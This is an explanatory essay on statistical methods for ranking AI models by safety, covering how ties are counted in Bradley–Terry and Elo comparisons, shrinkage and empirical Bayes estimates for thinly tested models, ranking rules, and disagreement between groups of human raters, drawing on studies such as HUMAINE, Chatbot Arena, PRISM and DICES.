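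AI laboratories reported Elo scores before Chatbot Arena existed, but the early Anthropic papers used Elo's scale rather than its update rule. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) fitted scores to contractors' choices of the more helpful and honest model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) added separate scores for harmlessness. Crowd workers talked to two models at once and chose between their answers at each turn. The researchers fitted Bradley–Terry strengths to all the choices together, so the order of the comparisons had no effect.

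*Safe RLHF* (2023) also fitted its scores to win rates between models. After three rounds of safety training, its Beaver model scored higher for harmlessness than Alpaca-7B, an earlier model, by 238 points when people judged the answers and by 268 points when GPT-4 did. These leads correspond to similar win rates, about 80% and 82%.

The instructions given to raters can matter more than the choice of judge. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports 8,135 harmlessness comparisons covering 24 versions of Anthropic's models. Earlier workers had chosen the more harmless answer. The new instructions told raters that, when two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objection over one that avoided the question. The gap between a model trained only to be helpful and one also trained to be harmless was much smaller than in the earlier work.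 The researchers attributed this mainly to the new instructions, although they had also hired workers from a different company. The harmlessness score of the model also trained to be harmless fell late in training, probably because its answers were becoming more evasive, not more harmful.

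## Counting ties

Anthropic's new instructions gave raters a way to choose between two equally harmless answers. Most evaluators let raters declare a tie instead, and must then decide how to score it. Ties matter more for safety than for general quality because in ordinary conversation both answers are usually harmless. For example, one of two recipes is often a little clearer, but neither is likely to hurt anyone.

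Suppose one model gives an unsafe answer to 1 ordinary prompt in 1,000 and another to 5 in 1,000. If their failures are independent and raters judge only safety, 1,000 comparisons will produce about 994 ties and 6 decisive votes.

### HUMAINE's five questions

The best data on how ties differ between questions come from HUMAINE, a project run by Prolific, which recruits research participants. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models side by side for at least three turns. Participants then picked a winner or declared a tie on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, "Trust, Ethics & Safety" and overall.

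Raters declared a tie 65% of the time on trust and safety but only 10% of the time on the overall winner. With 119,890 judgements spread evenly over five questions, trust and safety has about 8,400 decisive votes, an average of 22 for each pair of models, compared with about 57 per pair for the overall winner.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on every question, and the researchers estimated a 95.6% probability that it was the best model overall. Other models' ranks varied much more between questions. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second on fluidity, seventh on task performance and twelfth on trust and safety. Grok 3 ranked second on task performance but eighth on both communication style and fluidity.

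Rankings also varied with the age of the raters. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over. (The statistical model uses partial pooling, a form of shrinkage, to steady each group's estimates.)

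Older participants also declared more ties. On task performance, the tie rate rose from 32% in the youngest group to 39% in the oldest, so an evaluator who drops ties would give each participant in the oldest group about 10% less influence on that question than each one in the youngest.

### Dropping ties or counting half wins

The simplest treatments need only a model's wins w, losses l and ties t:

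score with ties dropped = w / (w + l)

score with half wins = (w + t/2) / (w + l + t)

In this invented example, raters compare models A and B with the same opponent, C, and a win means the model's answer was safer than C's:

| Model | Wins | Losses | Ties | Ties dropped | Half wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 88 | 10 / 12 = 83% | 54 / 100 = 54% |
| B | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60 / 90 = 67% | 65 / 100 = 65% |

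Dropping ties ranks A first, and counting each tie as half a win ranks B first. An evaluator who uses Bradley–Terry still has to choose how to enter the ties. The method puts A about 159 rating points ahead if they are left out and B about 80 points ahead if they count as half wins.

Dropping ties measures how often a model is safer than C when raters see a difference in safety between them. Counting ties as half wins reflects the number of times the model was safer than C minus the number of times it was less safe, over all the prompts. That difference is 8 in 100 for A and 30 in 100 for B.

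If raters label each answer safe or unsafe and call a tie whenever the labels match, a score that counts ties as half wins reflects the difference between the two models' failure counts. A win for A is a prompt on which only C failed, and a loss is one on which only A failed. Prompts on which both failed add equally to both models' totals, so wins minus losses equals C's failures minus A's. A failed on 8 fewer prompts than C, and B on 30 fewer. If A and B answered the same 100 prompts, B's failure rate is 22 percentage points lower than A's, however many of the ties were between unsafe answers.

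Dropping ties can be fairer when A and B answered different prompts. Suppose that every tie was between two safe answers. C then failed on 10 of A's prompts and 60 of B's, so B's prompts were much more dangerous. A failed a fifth as often as C did on the same prompts, and B failed half as often. B's half-win score is higher largely because B had more chances to improve on C. However, the ratio of losses to wins matches the ratio of failures only if both models rarely failed on the same prompt.

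A's lead is also less certain than B's. With ties dropped, A's score is based on 12 votes, and its lead of 159 points has a standard error of about 140. B's lead of 11 percentage points when ties count as half wins has a standard error of about 4.8, so it is statistically significant.

An evaluator deciding whether to replace C might care most about the losses, since those are the prompts on which the replacement is less safe. A was less safe than C on 2% of prompts, while B was less safe than C on 30%. Neither score shows this, so the separate figures for wins, losses and ties are worth publishing.

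### Adding ties to the Bradley–Terry formula

Statisticians have also built models that predict ties along with wins and losses. Roger Davidson published the most widely used one in 1970. With Δ as the difference in strength θᵢ − θⱼ, its probabilities are:

P(i wins) = e^(Δ/2) / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(j wins) = e^(−Δ/2) / Z

Z is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter ν sets how common ties are, and setting it to 0 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. For a given ν, ties are most likely when the two models are equally strong.

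HUMAINE uses this formula with η in place of Δ/2:

η = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + (uᵢ − uⱼ) / √3

Here u is the sum of a model's adjustments for the rater's age, ethnic and political groups. Each of the five questions has its own strengths and ν. Because η replaces Δ/2, a strength gap of 1 in HUMAINE is equivalent to a gap of 2 in the usual Bradley–Terry model. This difference in scale doesn't affect the ranking.

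HUMAINE then converts the strengths into expected points against the other 27 models, with 1 point for a win and half a point for a tie. High tie rates push these scores toward the average of 13.5. A model that is twice as likely to win as to lose against every opponent would score about 17.6 points if evenly matched models tied 10% of the time, but about 15.1 if they tied 65% of the time. The same advantage in decisive votes therefore produces a much smaller lead over the average score on the trust and safety question.

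Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that raters call a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold α:

P(i wins) = σ(Δ − α)

P(j wins) = σ(−Δ − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(i wins) − P(j wins)

In practice, the two formulas differ in how they treat decisive votes. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains that Davidson's formula separates into two stages, one that determines whether there is a tie and one that is an ordinary Bradley–Terry comparison. Rao and Kupper's formula can't be separated this way, because its threshold also affects which model wins the decisive votes.

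Modelling ties still involves a choice between dropping them and counting them as half wins, but the choice is less visible because it depends on how the tie parameter ν is set. If all pairs share one ν and meet equally often, Davidson's model ranks the AI models exactly as half wins do, according to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014). If every pair has its own ν, ties don't affect the strengths, so the ranking is the same as when ties are dropped.

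In the example, a shared ν puts B about 164 points ahead of A, and separate values put A about 159 points ahead. The shared value is wrong for these data, because it predicts about 51 ties for A and 47 for B, when there were 88 and 10. An evaluator should compare predicted and actual tie counts before trusting a single tie parameter.

A model designed for ties won't necessarily fit better, either. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) compared Davidson's model with dropping ties, counting each tie as half a win for both sides, and counting it as a full win for both. Unexpectedly, Davidson's model fitted the paper's data worst.

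### What modelling ties changed on Arena

The largest test of these models, *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli et al., 2024), used 1,374,996 comparisons from Arena, of which 20.4% were ties. It compared the standard treatments with one that lets the threshold differ between pairs. Estimating every threshold separately would take too much data, so Ameli and colleagues built the thresholds from a small set of numbers for each model. In the simplest version, a pair's threshold is the sum of one number for each of its two models. A model that often ties with every opponent, like A in the example, can then have a high number without this counting as evidence about its strength.

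The flexible thresholds fitted the votes better, although the improvement was smaller on votes left out of the fit. The thresholds hardly changed the ranking, and the order at the top was stable. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, ranged from 0.96 to 1, so the rankings disagreed on at most about 2% of pairs.

Rankings that are stable despite ties in general preference comparisons may not be stable on safety questions, where ties can be three times as common. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) added artificial ties to comparisons of text generation systems. When half the outcomes were ties, the rankings still had a correlation of 0.8 with the originals. Many models can still change rank at that level of correlation, especially those that were close to begin with.

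### Whether a tie means equal models

The Davidson model, the Rao-Kupper model and Elo all treat a tie as evidence that two AI models are close in strength. Elo counts a tie as half a win, so if a model rated 1200 ties with one rated 1000, the higher-rated model loses about 8 points when K = 32.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found little support for this in three sets of Arena votes. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, as labelled by GPT-4.1. They were about equally common whether two models' ratings were close or far apart, though slightly rarer in the widest tenth of gaps. When the researchers left ratings unchanged after a tie, predictions of later votes, including ties, improved by an average of 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system. Leaving out the same number of votes at random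 made no difference.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found the opposite pattern. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Arena, the median tie rate was 11.4%. It rose to 21.1% for pairs whose decisive votes were within 10 percentage points of an even split.

The two studies may have counted different things as ties. Arena offered visitors a "tie" button and a "both are bad" button. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed Arena votes in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* and found that visitors chose "tie" 18.7% of the time and "both are bad" 17.0% of the time. Together these make up 35.7% of votes, which is within the 30 to 40% that Tang, Zhang and colleagues describe as draws in their data. Lee's much lower figure suggests a narrower definition of a tie.

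For a safety ranking, "tie" and "both bad" votes mean nearly opposite things, because neither model has failed if both answers are safe, but both have failed if both answers are dangerous. Analysts often lose this information. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), for example, leaves out "both bad" votes and counts ordinary ties as half wins. That is reasonable for comparing preferences, but a safety evaluator who did the same would discard the prompts on which every model is dangerous.

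Keeping the "both are bad" votes creates a different problem, because people's standards change. Chen and colleagues followed 14 pairs of unchanged models that visitors compared often in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. The same visitors became harsher over time, and changes in their prompts didn't account for the rise. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat.

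If "both are bad" counts as half a win for each side, this drift alone moves scores toward 50%. A model that wins 70% of its decisive votes would fall from about 63% to 62% if "both are bad" votes rose by that much and ordinary ties stayed at 18.7%. Comparing the share of unsafe answers between years is a larger risk. Chen and colleagues show that unchanged models judged in the same period can serve as a reference. Subtracting the monthly change in verdicts on other models' pairs reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19.

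### Equal safety or an uninformative test

HUMAINE's 65% tie rate could mean that the 28 models were about equally safe, or that the conversations gave people little to judge. Petrova and colleagues mention both possibilities but favour the second. Participants chose their own topics, and 71.5% of conversations were requests for information. Sport, technology and cooking were among the most common subjects. Few such conversations would lead a model to do anything dangerous.

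Participants may have missed real differences between answers about health, the most common subject at 12.9%. Someone asking about a drug interaction usually can't tell which of two confident answers leaves out a warning. The question also combined safety with reliability and transparency, so even the votes that picked a winner aren't purely about harm. Magistral Medium's twelfth place is therefore weak evidence that it is more dangerous than the models above it.

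Some ties come from how judges record their verdicts. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and 66.5% of pairs tied. When it compared 7,000 pairs directly, only 3.9% tied. Among pairs with equal scores but a known better answer, the direct comparison nearly always produced a winner and was right 78.5% of the time. The test measured quality, not safety, but it shows that equal scores are poor evidence that two answers are equally good. The 42% of EPFL comparisons that tied on a five-point harmlessness scale may include many pairs that do differ in harmlessness.

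An evaluator can check whether ties are right by giving a sample of tied pairs to specialists. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses human agreement this way to interpret ties from AI judges. If people agree on which answer is better, the judge has missed a difference. Otherwise, the tie is probably right. In safety evaluations, the specialists should also say whether both answers were acceptable.

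Prompts chosen to provoke unsafe answers would reduce the number of ties. Suppose the two models from the start of this section fail on 10% and 30% of such prompts. If the failures are independent, 1,000 comparisons would give about 340 decisive votes instead of 6, along with 630 ties between safe answers and 30 between unsafe ones. By Lee's formula for the number of decisive votes needed, telling the models apart reliably would take roughly 90 comparisons, compared with about 4,000 on ordinary prompts.

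For this reason, Petrova and colleagues recommend specialised scenarios, such as requests for high-stakes advice. Prolific now has a separate alignment leaderboard based on 904 multi-turn scenarios that put models under pressure and test behaviours including safety, honesty and manipulation.

Provocative prompts that are too hard can still be uninformative, because both models fail and the votes tie again. Provocative prompts also change what the ranking measures, since a model that refuses every suspicious request may win easily on them and still give worse medical advice than its rivals in ordinary use. An evaluator who needs to know how models handle both provocative and ordinary prompts should test each separately and report how many ties in each test were between unsafe answers.

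## Shrinking the scores of thinly tested models

A model with few judgements is more likely than a well-tested one to get an extreme score by chance. Suppose 100 models all have a true failure rate of 5%. If evaluators judge 20 answers from each, about 36 of the models will have no failures and about 8 will have failure rates of 15% or more. With 2,000 answers from each, nearly all the observed rates would fall between 4% and 6%. If a ranking included both groups, the thinly tested models would fill the top and bottom places, even though all the models are equally safe.

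Statisticians know this problem from league tables of hospitals and schools, and they usually address it with shrinkage. Marshall and Spiegelhalter concluded in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* that ranks are extremely unreliable summaries of performance, and that institutions with few cases may get undeserved blame or credit.

### Shrinking a failure rate

Suppose the average failure rate in a field of models is μ, and the prior strength is M answers. If a model gave x unsafe answers out of n, its shrunken rate is:

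shrunken rate = (x + Mμ) / (n + M)

This has the same effect as adding M imaginary answers to the model's record, of which a share μ are unsafe. Here is how it affects three models when the field average is 5%:

| Model | Unsafe answers | Raw rate | Prior strength 5 | Prior strength 10 | Prior strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 of 20 | 0% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Y | 20 of 2,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
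| Z | 10 of 500 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.5% |

X ranks first by raw rate and last with a prior strength of 100. To find where X and Y change places, set their shrunken rates equal:

0.05M / (20 + M) = (20 + 0.05M) / (2,000 + M)

Multiplying out gives 79M = 400, so X falls behind Y at a prior strength M of about 5.1 answers, and behind Z at about 14.3. Y stays ahead of Z at any prior strength. If all three models had the same number of answers, shrinkage would move their rates closer together without changing their order.

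The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The evaluator first describes how true failure rates vary across the field, using a beta distribution. This is the prior, and its density at a failure rate p is proportional to:

p^(Mμ − 1) × (1 − p)^(M(1 − μ) − 1)

The probability of x unsafe answers out of n is proportional to p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x). Multiplying the two gives the posterior distribution, which describes what the evaluator should believe about p after seeing the answers:

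p^(x + Mμ − 1) × (1 − p)^(n − x + M(1 − μ) − 1)

This is another beta distribution, and its mean is the shrunken rate.

### Estimating the prior strength

The prior strength depends on how much models really differ. If they all have similar failure rates, a score far from the average is probably luck, so M should be large. If they differ widely, M should be small. For a beta distribution, the variance of the true rates, τ², determines M:

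M = μ(1 − μ) / τ² − 1

Evaluators can't observe τ² directly, because the observed rates vary by chance as well. If every model has n answers and the observed rates have variance V, then approximately:

τ² = V − μ(1 − μ) / n

Suppose 20 models each gave 200 answers, their average failure rate is 5%, and their observed rates have a standard deviation of 2.66 percentage points. V is about 7.1 squared points. Chance accounts for 2.4 of these, which leaves 4.7 for real differences, so M is about 100. Estimating the prior from the same models in this way is called empirical Bayes. When the models have different numbers of answers, a computer can instead find the μ and M that make the observed counts most probable.

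An estimate from 20 models is rough, and in this example a 95% interval for M, the prior strength, would run from about 36 to 275. X would still rank last at either end of that range, so the ranking of X, Y and Z is much more certain than the value of M. The estimate also fails if the observed rates vary no more than chance would predict. In that case τ² comes out at zero or below, and the formula moves every model's score all the way to the average.

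X keeps first place only if the prior strength, M, is below about 5. A beta distribution with a strength of 5 and a mean of 5% implies that about half of all models have true failure rates below 1%, while a few fail very often. That could be true of some safety tests, so an evaluator should check how failure rates vary across the models rather than choose a prior strength by habit.

### Shrinking an average score

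For average scores, the usual method assumes normal distributions. Model i has an observed mean yᵢ with sampling variance Dᵢ, which is the square of its standard error. The true means vary across the field with mean μ and variance A. The shrunken mean is:

shrunken mean = μ + (1 − Bᵢ)(yᵢ − μ), where Bᵢ = Dᵢ / (Dᵢ + A)

Bᵢ is the fraction of the distance to the average that model i's score moves. If individual scores have variance s², a model with n scores has Dᵢ = s²/n. The prior strength, s²/A, is the number of scores at which a model's score moves halfway to the average.

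Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that shrinkage can reduce the total squared error whatever the true means are, provided there are at least three of them. In 1961 he and Willard James published a simple formula for doing it. When all the sampling variances equal 1 and the k observed means also supply the average, the formula estimates B as:

B = (k − 3) / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Many statisticians doubted that shrinking estimates would help much in practice. John Tukey said in 1972 that it would reduce error by no more than 10%. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, tested it on 18 baseball players, using each player's first 45 times at bat in 1970 to predict his average for the rest of the season. The formula moved each player's early average 79% of the way toward the group's average. Total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and predictions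 improved for 15 of the 18 players.

The players had equal numbers of attempts, so shrinkage didn't change their order. Sample sizes differed in Efron and Morris's other main example, which covered rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. One city had the lowest rate, with 66.5% fewer cases than expected for the ages of its residents, but its standard error was 21.6 points. Shrinkage moved its estimate to 14.0% below expectation. Another city, at 29.6% below with a standard error of 6.4 points, moved only to 22.5% below and then had the lowest estimate. X and Y also change places because shrinkage moves less certain estimates further.

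### Priors for Bradley–Terry strengths

The penalty that keeps an undefeated model's Bradley–Terry strength finite can come from a prior. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the fit maximises:

Σ wᵢⱼ ln σ(θᵢ − θⱼ) − Σ θᵢ² / (2s²)

At the maximum, each model's actual wins minus its predicted wins equals θᵢ/s². For an undefeated model, this difference shrinks as its score θᵢ rises, while θᵢ/s² grows, so the two are equal at a finite score.

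Suppose s is 1, or about 174 rating points, and all the opponents have average strength. A model that won its only comparison is rated about 70 points above average. One that won 30 out of 30 is rated about 420 points above average, and one that won 3,000 out of 3,000 is rated about 1,070 points above.

Aczel and colleagues use a gamma distribution as the prior for e^θ. Its shape parameter acts much like extra wins given to every model. They tested different shapes on 4,074 comparisons of 28 image compression models, repeatedly resampling the raters and comparing the results with an official leaderboard. With a standard Bayesian Bradley–Terry model, the winner matched the leaderboard's in 76.9% of resamples at a shape of 5 and in 99.5% at a shape of 100. Agreement across the whole ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, fell slightly from 0.924 to 0.904.

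The prior therefore strongly affected which model ranked first but had little effect on the overall order. This doesn't show that a strong prior is generally better, since the official leaderboard may be wrong. Two of the researchers also worked for the company that funded the data collection and offers ranking services of this kind.

Too strong a prior weakens Bradley–Terry's adjustment for the strength of each model's opponents. As the prior gets stronger, all the estimated strengths move towards the average, and their order approaches a ranking by wins minus losses. That ranking ignores who the opponents were and favours good models that had more comparisons.

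### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model shrinks estimates at several levels. For example, it can pull an AI model's failure rate on each prompt toward that AI model's average, and each AI model's average toward the average for all the AI models compared. HUMAINE's estimates for age groups and the multilingual jailbreak study's adjustments for individual prompts use similar methods.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses this structure to decide when an evaluation has collected enough answers. It groups repeated answers by prompt, and prompts by combination of model and task. Partial pooling, which lets the groups differ but shrinks their estimates toward one another, gives steadier results than treating the groups as identical or estimating each one separately. The advantage is greatest when some prompts have many more answers than others, as happens when testing stops earlier on some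 prompts.

*DEPART* (2026) analyses accuracy by AI model, benchmark and language, which are crossed rather than nested because the same language appears under every model and benchmark. Many combinations of language and benchmark have only a single trial. A hierarchical model can use the rest of the data to stabilise the estimates for these combinations. It can also estimate how much of the variation comes from the language itself and how much from its combination with a particular AI model or benchmark.

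Tests can also differ in size. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a beta-binomial model to combine scores from several tasks. Shrinkage makes noise from a task with few questions less likely to dominate a comparison between models.

Leaving out the prompt level can make a well-tested model look better tested than it is. Suppose Y's 2,000 answers came from 200 prompts answered 10 times each, with a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt. They would give about as much information as 364 independent answers. With a prior strength of 100, Y's shrunken rate would be 1.9% instead of 1.2%.

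*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) addresses a related problem, that similar prompts may produce correlated results. It groups prompts by their embeddings, which are numerical representations of their meaning. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies mixtures of beta distributions to small evaluations, but it assumes that results are independent and doesn't account for shared question difficulty. Its task data come only from reasoning benchmarks, so its findings may not carry over to safety tests, where one type of attack can defeat a model on many prompts.

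Raters can form another level. Lamparth and colleagues gave each clinician two additional terms in a Bradley–Terry model:

P(i beats j) = σ(γ + α(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The slope α describes how sharply a clinician separates good options from bad ones, and the offset γ allows for other differences in how that clinician chooses.

### Three ways to rank the results

After shrinkage, each model has a posterior distribution rather than a single known failure rate. Evaluators can rank models by the mean of that distribution, by expected rank or by the probability of being the safest. A model's expected rank is:

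expected rank = 1 + the sum, over all other models, of the probability that the other model is safer

These rules can disagree when some models are much less certain than others. With a prior strength of 10, the results for X, Y and Z are:

| Model | Posterior mean failure rate | Expected rank | Probability of being safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.7% | 1.7 | 55% |
| Y | 1.0% | 1.6 | 43% |
| Z | 2.1% | 2.7 | 2% |

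Y ranks first by posterior mean and, narrowly, by expected rank, but X has the highest probability of being safest. X's true failure rate is probably close to zero, but there is about an 8% chance that it exceeds 5%, while for Y that chance is negligible. The probability of being safest depends only on how likely X is to come first, so it ignores how high X's failure rate could be when it doesn't. With a prior strength of 100, X's probability of being safest falls to about 2%, and all three rules rank Y first.

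The posterior mean is usually the best of the three for choosing a model to deploy, because multiplying it by the number of future answers gives the expected number of unsafe ones. The probability of being safest is more useful for deciding which models to test further. X would be a good candidate, because another few hundred answers could show whether it is really exceptional. Lin, Louis and colleagues likewise choose the ranking rule according to which mistakes matter, and they develop rules for sorting units into those above and below a cut-off.

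Expected rank comes from work on schools. *Empirical Bayes Ranking Methods* (Laird and Louis, 1989) ranked 18 British secondary schools by the predicted results of a pupil with a given score on a verbal reasoning test. For a score of 85, school 17 came first by its raw estimate and 14th by its posterior mean. None of the school's pupils had scored that low, so its raw estimate was an extrapolation with a very large error.

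Ranking by expected rank moves schools with uncertain estimates toward the middle, even after shrinkage. School 18 had a slightly higher posterior mean than school 2, at 12.8 against 12.3, but its estimate was more than twice as uncertain. School 2 ranked ahead, with an expected rank of 5.1 against 5.4 for school 18.

Estimating the prior adds uncertainty to the ranks. For pupils who scored 110, school 17 had an expected rank of 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.8. When Laird and Louis allowed for having estimated the prior from only 18 schools, the expected rank became 2.7 and its standard deviation rose to 3.0. A ranking of 20 AI models could have a similar problem, because its prior would also be estimated from few models.

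*Incorporating natural variation into IVF clinic league tables* (Lingsma, Eijkemans and Steyerberg, 2009) applied expected rank to fertility clinics. Ordinary rankings of these clinics don't show how much of the difference between them is due to chance.

No ranking rule treats precisely and imprecisely measured models perfectly evenly. *Making the cut* (Henderson and Newton, 2016) found that ranking by raw estimates puts too many imprecisely measured units at the top, while ranking by posterior means or expected ranks puts too many precisely measured ones there. Its alternative uses each unit's probability of belonging in the true top 1%, top 2% and so on to maximise the expected overlap between the reported and true lists at every length.

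Ranking by statistical significance is worse for this purpose. Louis explains in *Performance of Optimal Bayesian Ranking Methods* that it unfairly penalises units with precise estimates, because a test can detect their faults more easily. A model that failed on 6% of 10,000 answers is significantly worse than a field average of 5%, but one that failed on 3 of 20 (15%) is not, so ranking by significance would make the first model look more dangerous.

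Even the best rule can't make up for a lack of data. In *Invidious Comparisons*, Gu and Koenker (2020) calculated how well an ideal rule could pick the top tenth of a large group if it knew exactly how true quality varied. When chance and true quality contributed equally to the variance in scores, as they do when every model has only as many scores as the prior strength, 53% of its picks didn't belong in the top tenth. When true quality contributed five times as much variance as chance, 30% still didn't belong.

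### When a model is unlike its group

Shrinkage lowers the total error across a group, but it can increase the error for an individual. Roberto Clemente, one of the baseball players Efron and Morris studied, had an early average of .400. The formula reduced this to .290, but he averaged .346 for the rest of the season. Anyone who knew his record from earlier years would have expected him to do better than the formula predicted.

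Efron and Morris also tried a version that limits how far any score can move. With a limit of about 0.68 standard errors, Clemente's estimate was .351, very close to the truth. Total error for the 18 players rose from 5.0 to about 5.8, still a third of the error without shrinkage.

For AI safety, the more serious mistake is to make an unusually dangerous model look ordinary. Suppose a model gives 10 unsafe answers out of 20. With a field average of 5% and a prior strength of 100, its shrunken rate is 12.5%. But a model with a true failure rate of 12.5% would give 10 or more unsafe answers in only about one in 20,000 such tests. The prior clearly doesn't fit this model, so an evaluator should investigate the model rather than publish the 12.5%.

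A more flexible prior can help. Gu and Koenker estimate its shape from the data instead of assuming a normal curve, so it can include a small cluster of unusual units. This works better with hundreds of units than with 20, because a small group provides little information about rare types.

### Which group to shrink toward

Shrinkage assumes that the evaluator has no reason, before seeing the results, to expect one model to be safer than another. Statisticians call such models exchangeable. In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) make this their default assumption for schools and hospitals, but only after adjusting for factors such as pupils' earlier attainment or the severity of patients' illnesses.

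Evaluators often know beforehand about differences between AI models, such as which developer made each one. Suppose the other models from X's developer fail on an average of 1% of answers. If the evaluator shrinks X toward that average with a prior strength of 100, X's estimated failure rate is 0.8% and it moves back into first place. If the developer's average is 10% instead, X's estimated rate is 8.3% and it ranks last, even though the evaluator has the same 20 safe answers from X in both cases.

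The results for the British schools also depended on the group. Schools 17 and 18 were single-sex and had much higher-scoring intakes than the other 16. When Laird and Louis considered only those 16, most of the methods that treated schools as members of a common group gave nearly identical rankings.

A hierarchical model can make the choice of group less arbitrary by shrinking each score toward both the developer's average and the average of the wider field. It gives the developer's average more weight if models from the same developer have had similar scores in the past. But most developers have only a few models in any test, so there may be too little data to determine the right weight. Evaluators should choose the groups before they see the results, and also publish the ranking under any other reasonable grouping.

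### Biased tests and other developers' records

Shrinkage corrects for chance but not for bias. If Y's 2,000 answers came from unusually easy prompts, its rate would barely move, because the formula uses the number of answers and not the difficulty of the prompts. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter write that "No amount of fancy statistical footwork will overcome basic inadequacies" in the data. Shrinkage can even make a biased comparison worse. If X faced harder prompts and still gave no unsafe answers, shrinkage could move its score a long way.

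X's developer could also fairly object that its model has never failed, yet the ranking gives it a failure rate of 4.2% because of other companies' models. But 4.2% is a prediction about future answers, and 20 answers are too few to support a much better one. A raw rate of 0% would also be a prediction, and probably a worse one. Showing the count of 0 failures in 20 answers beside the 4.2% would make clear that it isn't X's observed failure rate.

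The developer can improve X's rank by allowing more testing. With a prior strength of 100, X would move ahead of Y after 321 answers without a failure.

The developer of an unsafe model has the opposite incentive, which is to limit evaluators' access to it. If a model fails on 15% of answers, a typical test of 20 would find 3 failures, and its shrunken rate would be 6.7%. After 2,000 answers, the rate would be about 14.5%. A ranking can remove much of this advantage by requiring a minimum number of answers and listing models with fewer as insufficiently tested, without a rank.

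## Combining groups of raters who disagree

Two raters may disagree about whether an answer is safe because of mistakes or because they hold lasting, different views. Collecting more judgements averages out the mistakes but not the difference in views, so the ranking depends on how many judgements came from each side. Collecting more answers from a model makes its score more precise, but researchers still have to decide who should judge those answers.

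### Telling mistakes from lasting disagreement

One check for carelessness is to have the same person judge the same answer twice. If people give the same rating both times but still disagree with one another, carelessness can't explain most of their differences.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected some data of this kind by accident for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, most of whom then talked with some of 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored each answer by preference, not safety, on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as 1 to 100.

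In 44 cases, two or more models gave a participant identical answers to the same message. The participant's scores for these answers differed by 5.8 points on average, with a median of 1. In 40 other cases, different people scored the same answer to the same message, and their highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average. These figures probably overstate the contrast, because participants scored the identical answers in the same sitting and could easily match their scores. Many of the exchanges were also just greetings. Even so, a sixfold difference is hard to attribute to imprecise use of the rating slider.

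Lasting differences can still have two causes. Someone who gives every model low scores may be a severe rater, or may belong to a community that all the models serve badly. Kirk and colleagues point out that their data can't distinguish between the two. Correcting for severity is right in the first case, but in the second it removes evidence of a real complaint. In PRISM, normalising each person's scores barely changed the ranking of the models.

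### Safety labels from a varied crowd

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides safety labels from far more people per conversation than usual. In one part of the dataset, 123 Americans of varied age, gender and ethnicity each labeled all 350 conversations, in which a person had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar faults, and a rater who answered "yes" to any of them was counted as judging the conversation unsafe.

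The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 verdicts per conversation. About 60% of all verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Trust and safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts labelled 30% of the conversations unsafe when the crowd labelled them safe, and only 4% safe when the crowd labelled them unsafe. The crowd may have missed dangers that the experts are trained to see, or it may have judged the experts' rules too strict. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to tell sincere differences from error. Their own filter has this problem, because a rater who labels every conversation "safe" could be inattentive or could sincerely believe that they are all safe.

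*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analysed 1,340 chatbot conversations, each rated by 60 to 104 people. It found strong effects for combinations of ethnicity and gender, using a model that accounted for repeated raters and conversations. A rater pool that matches the population on each trait separately could therefore still have the wrong mix of trait combinations.

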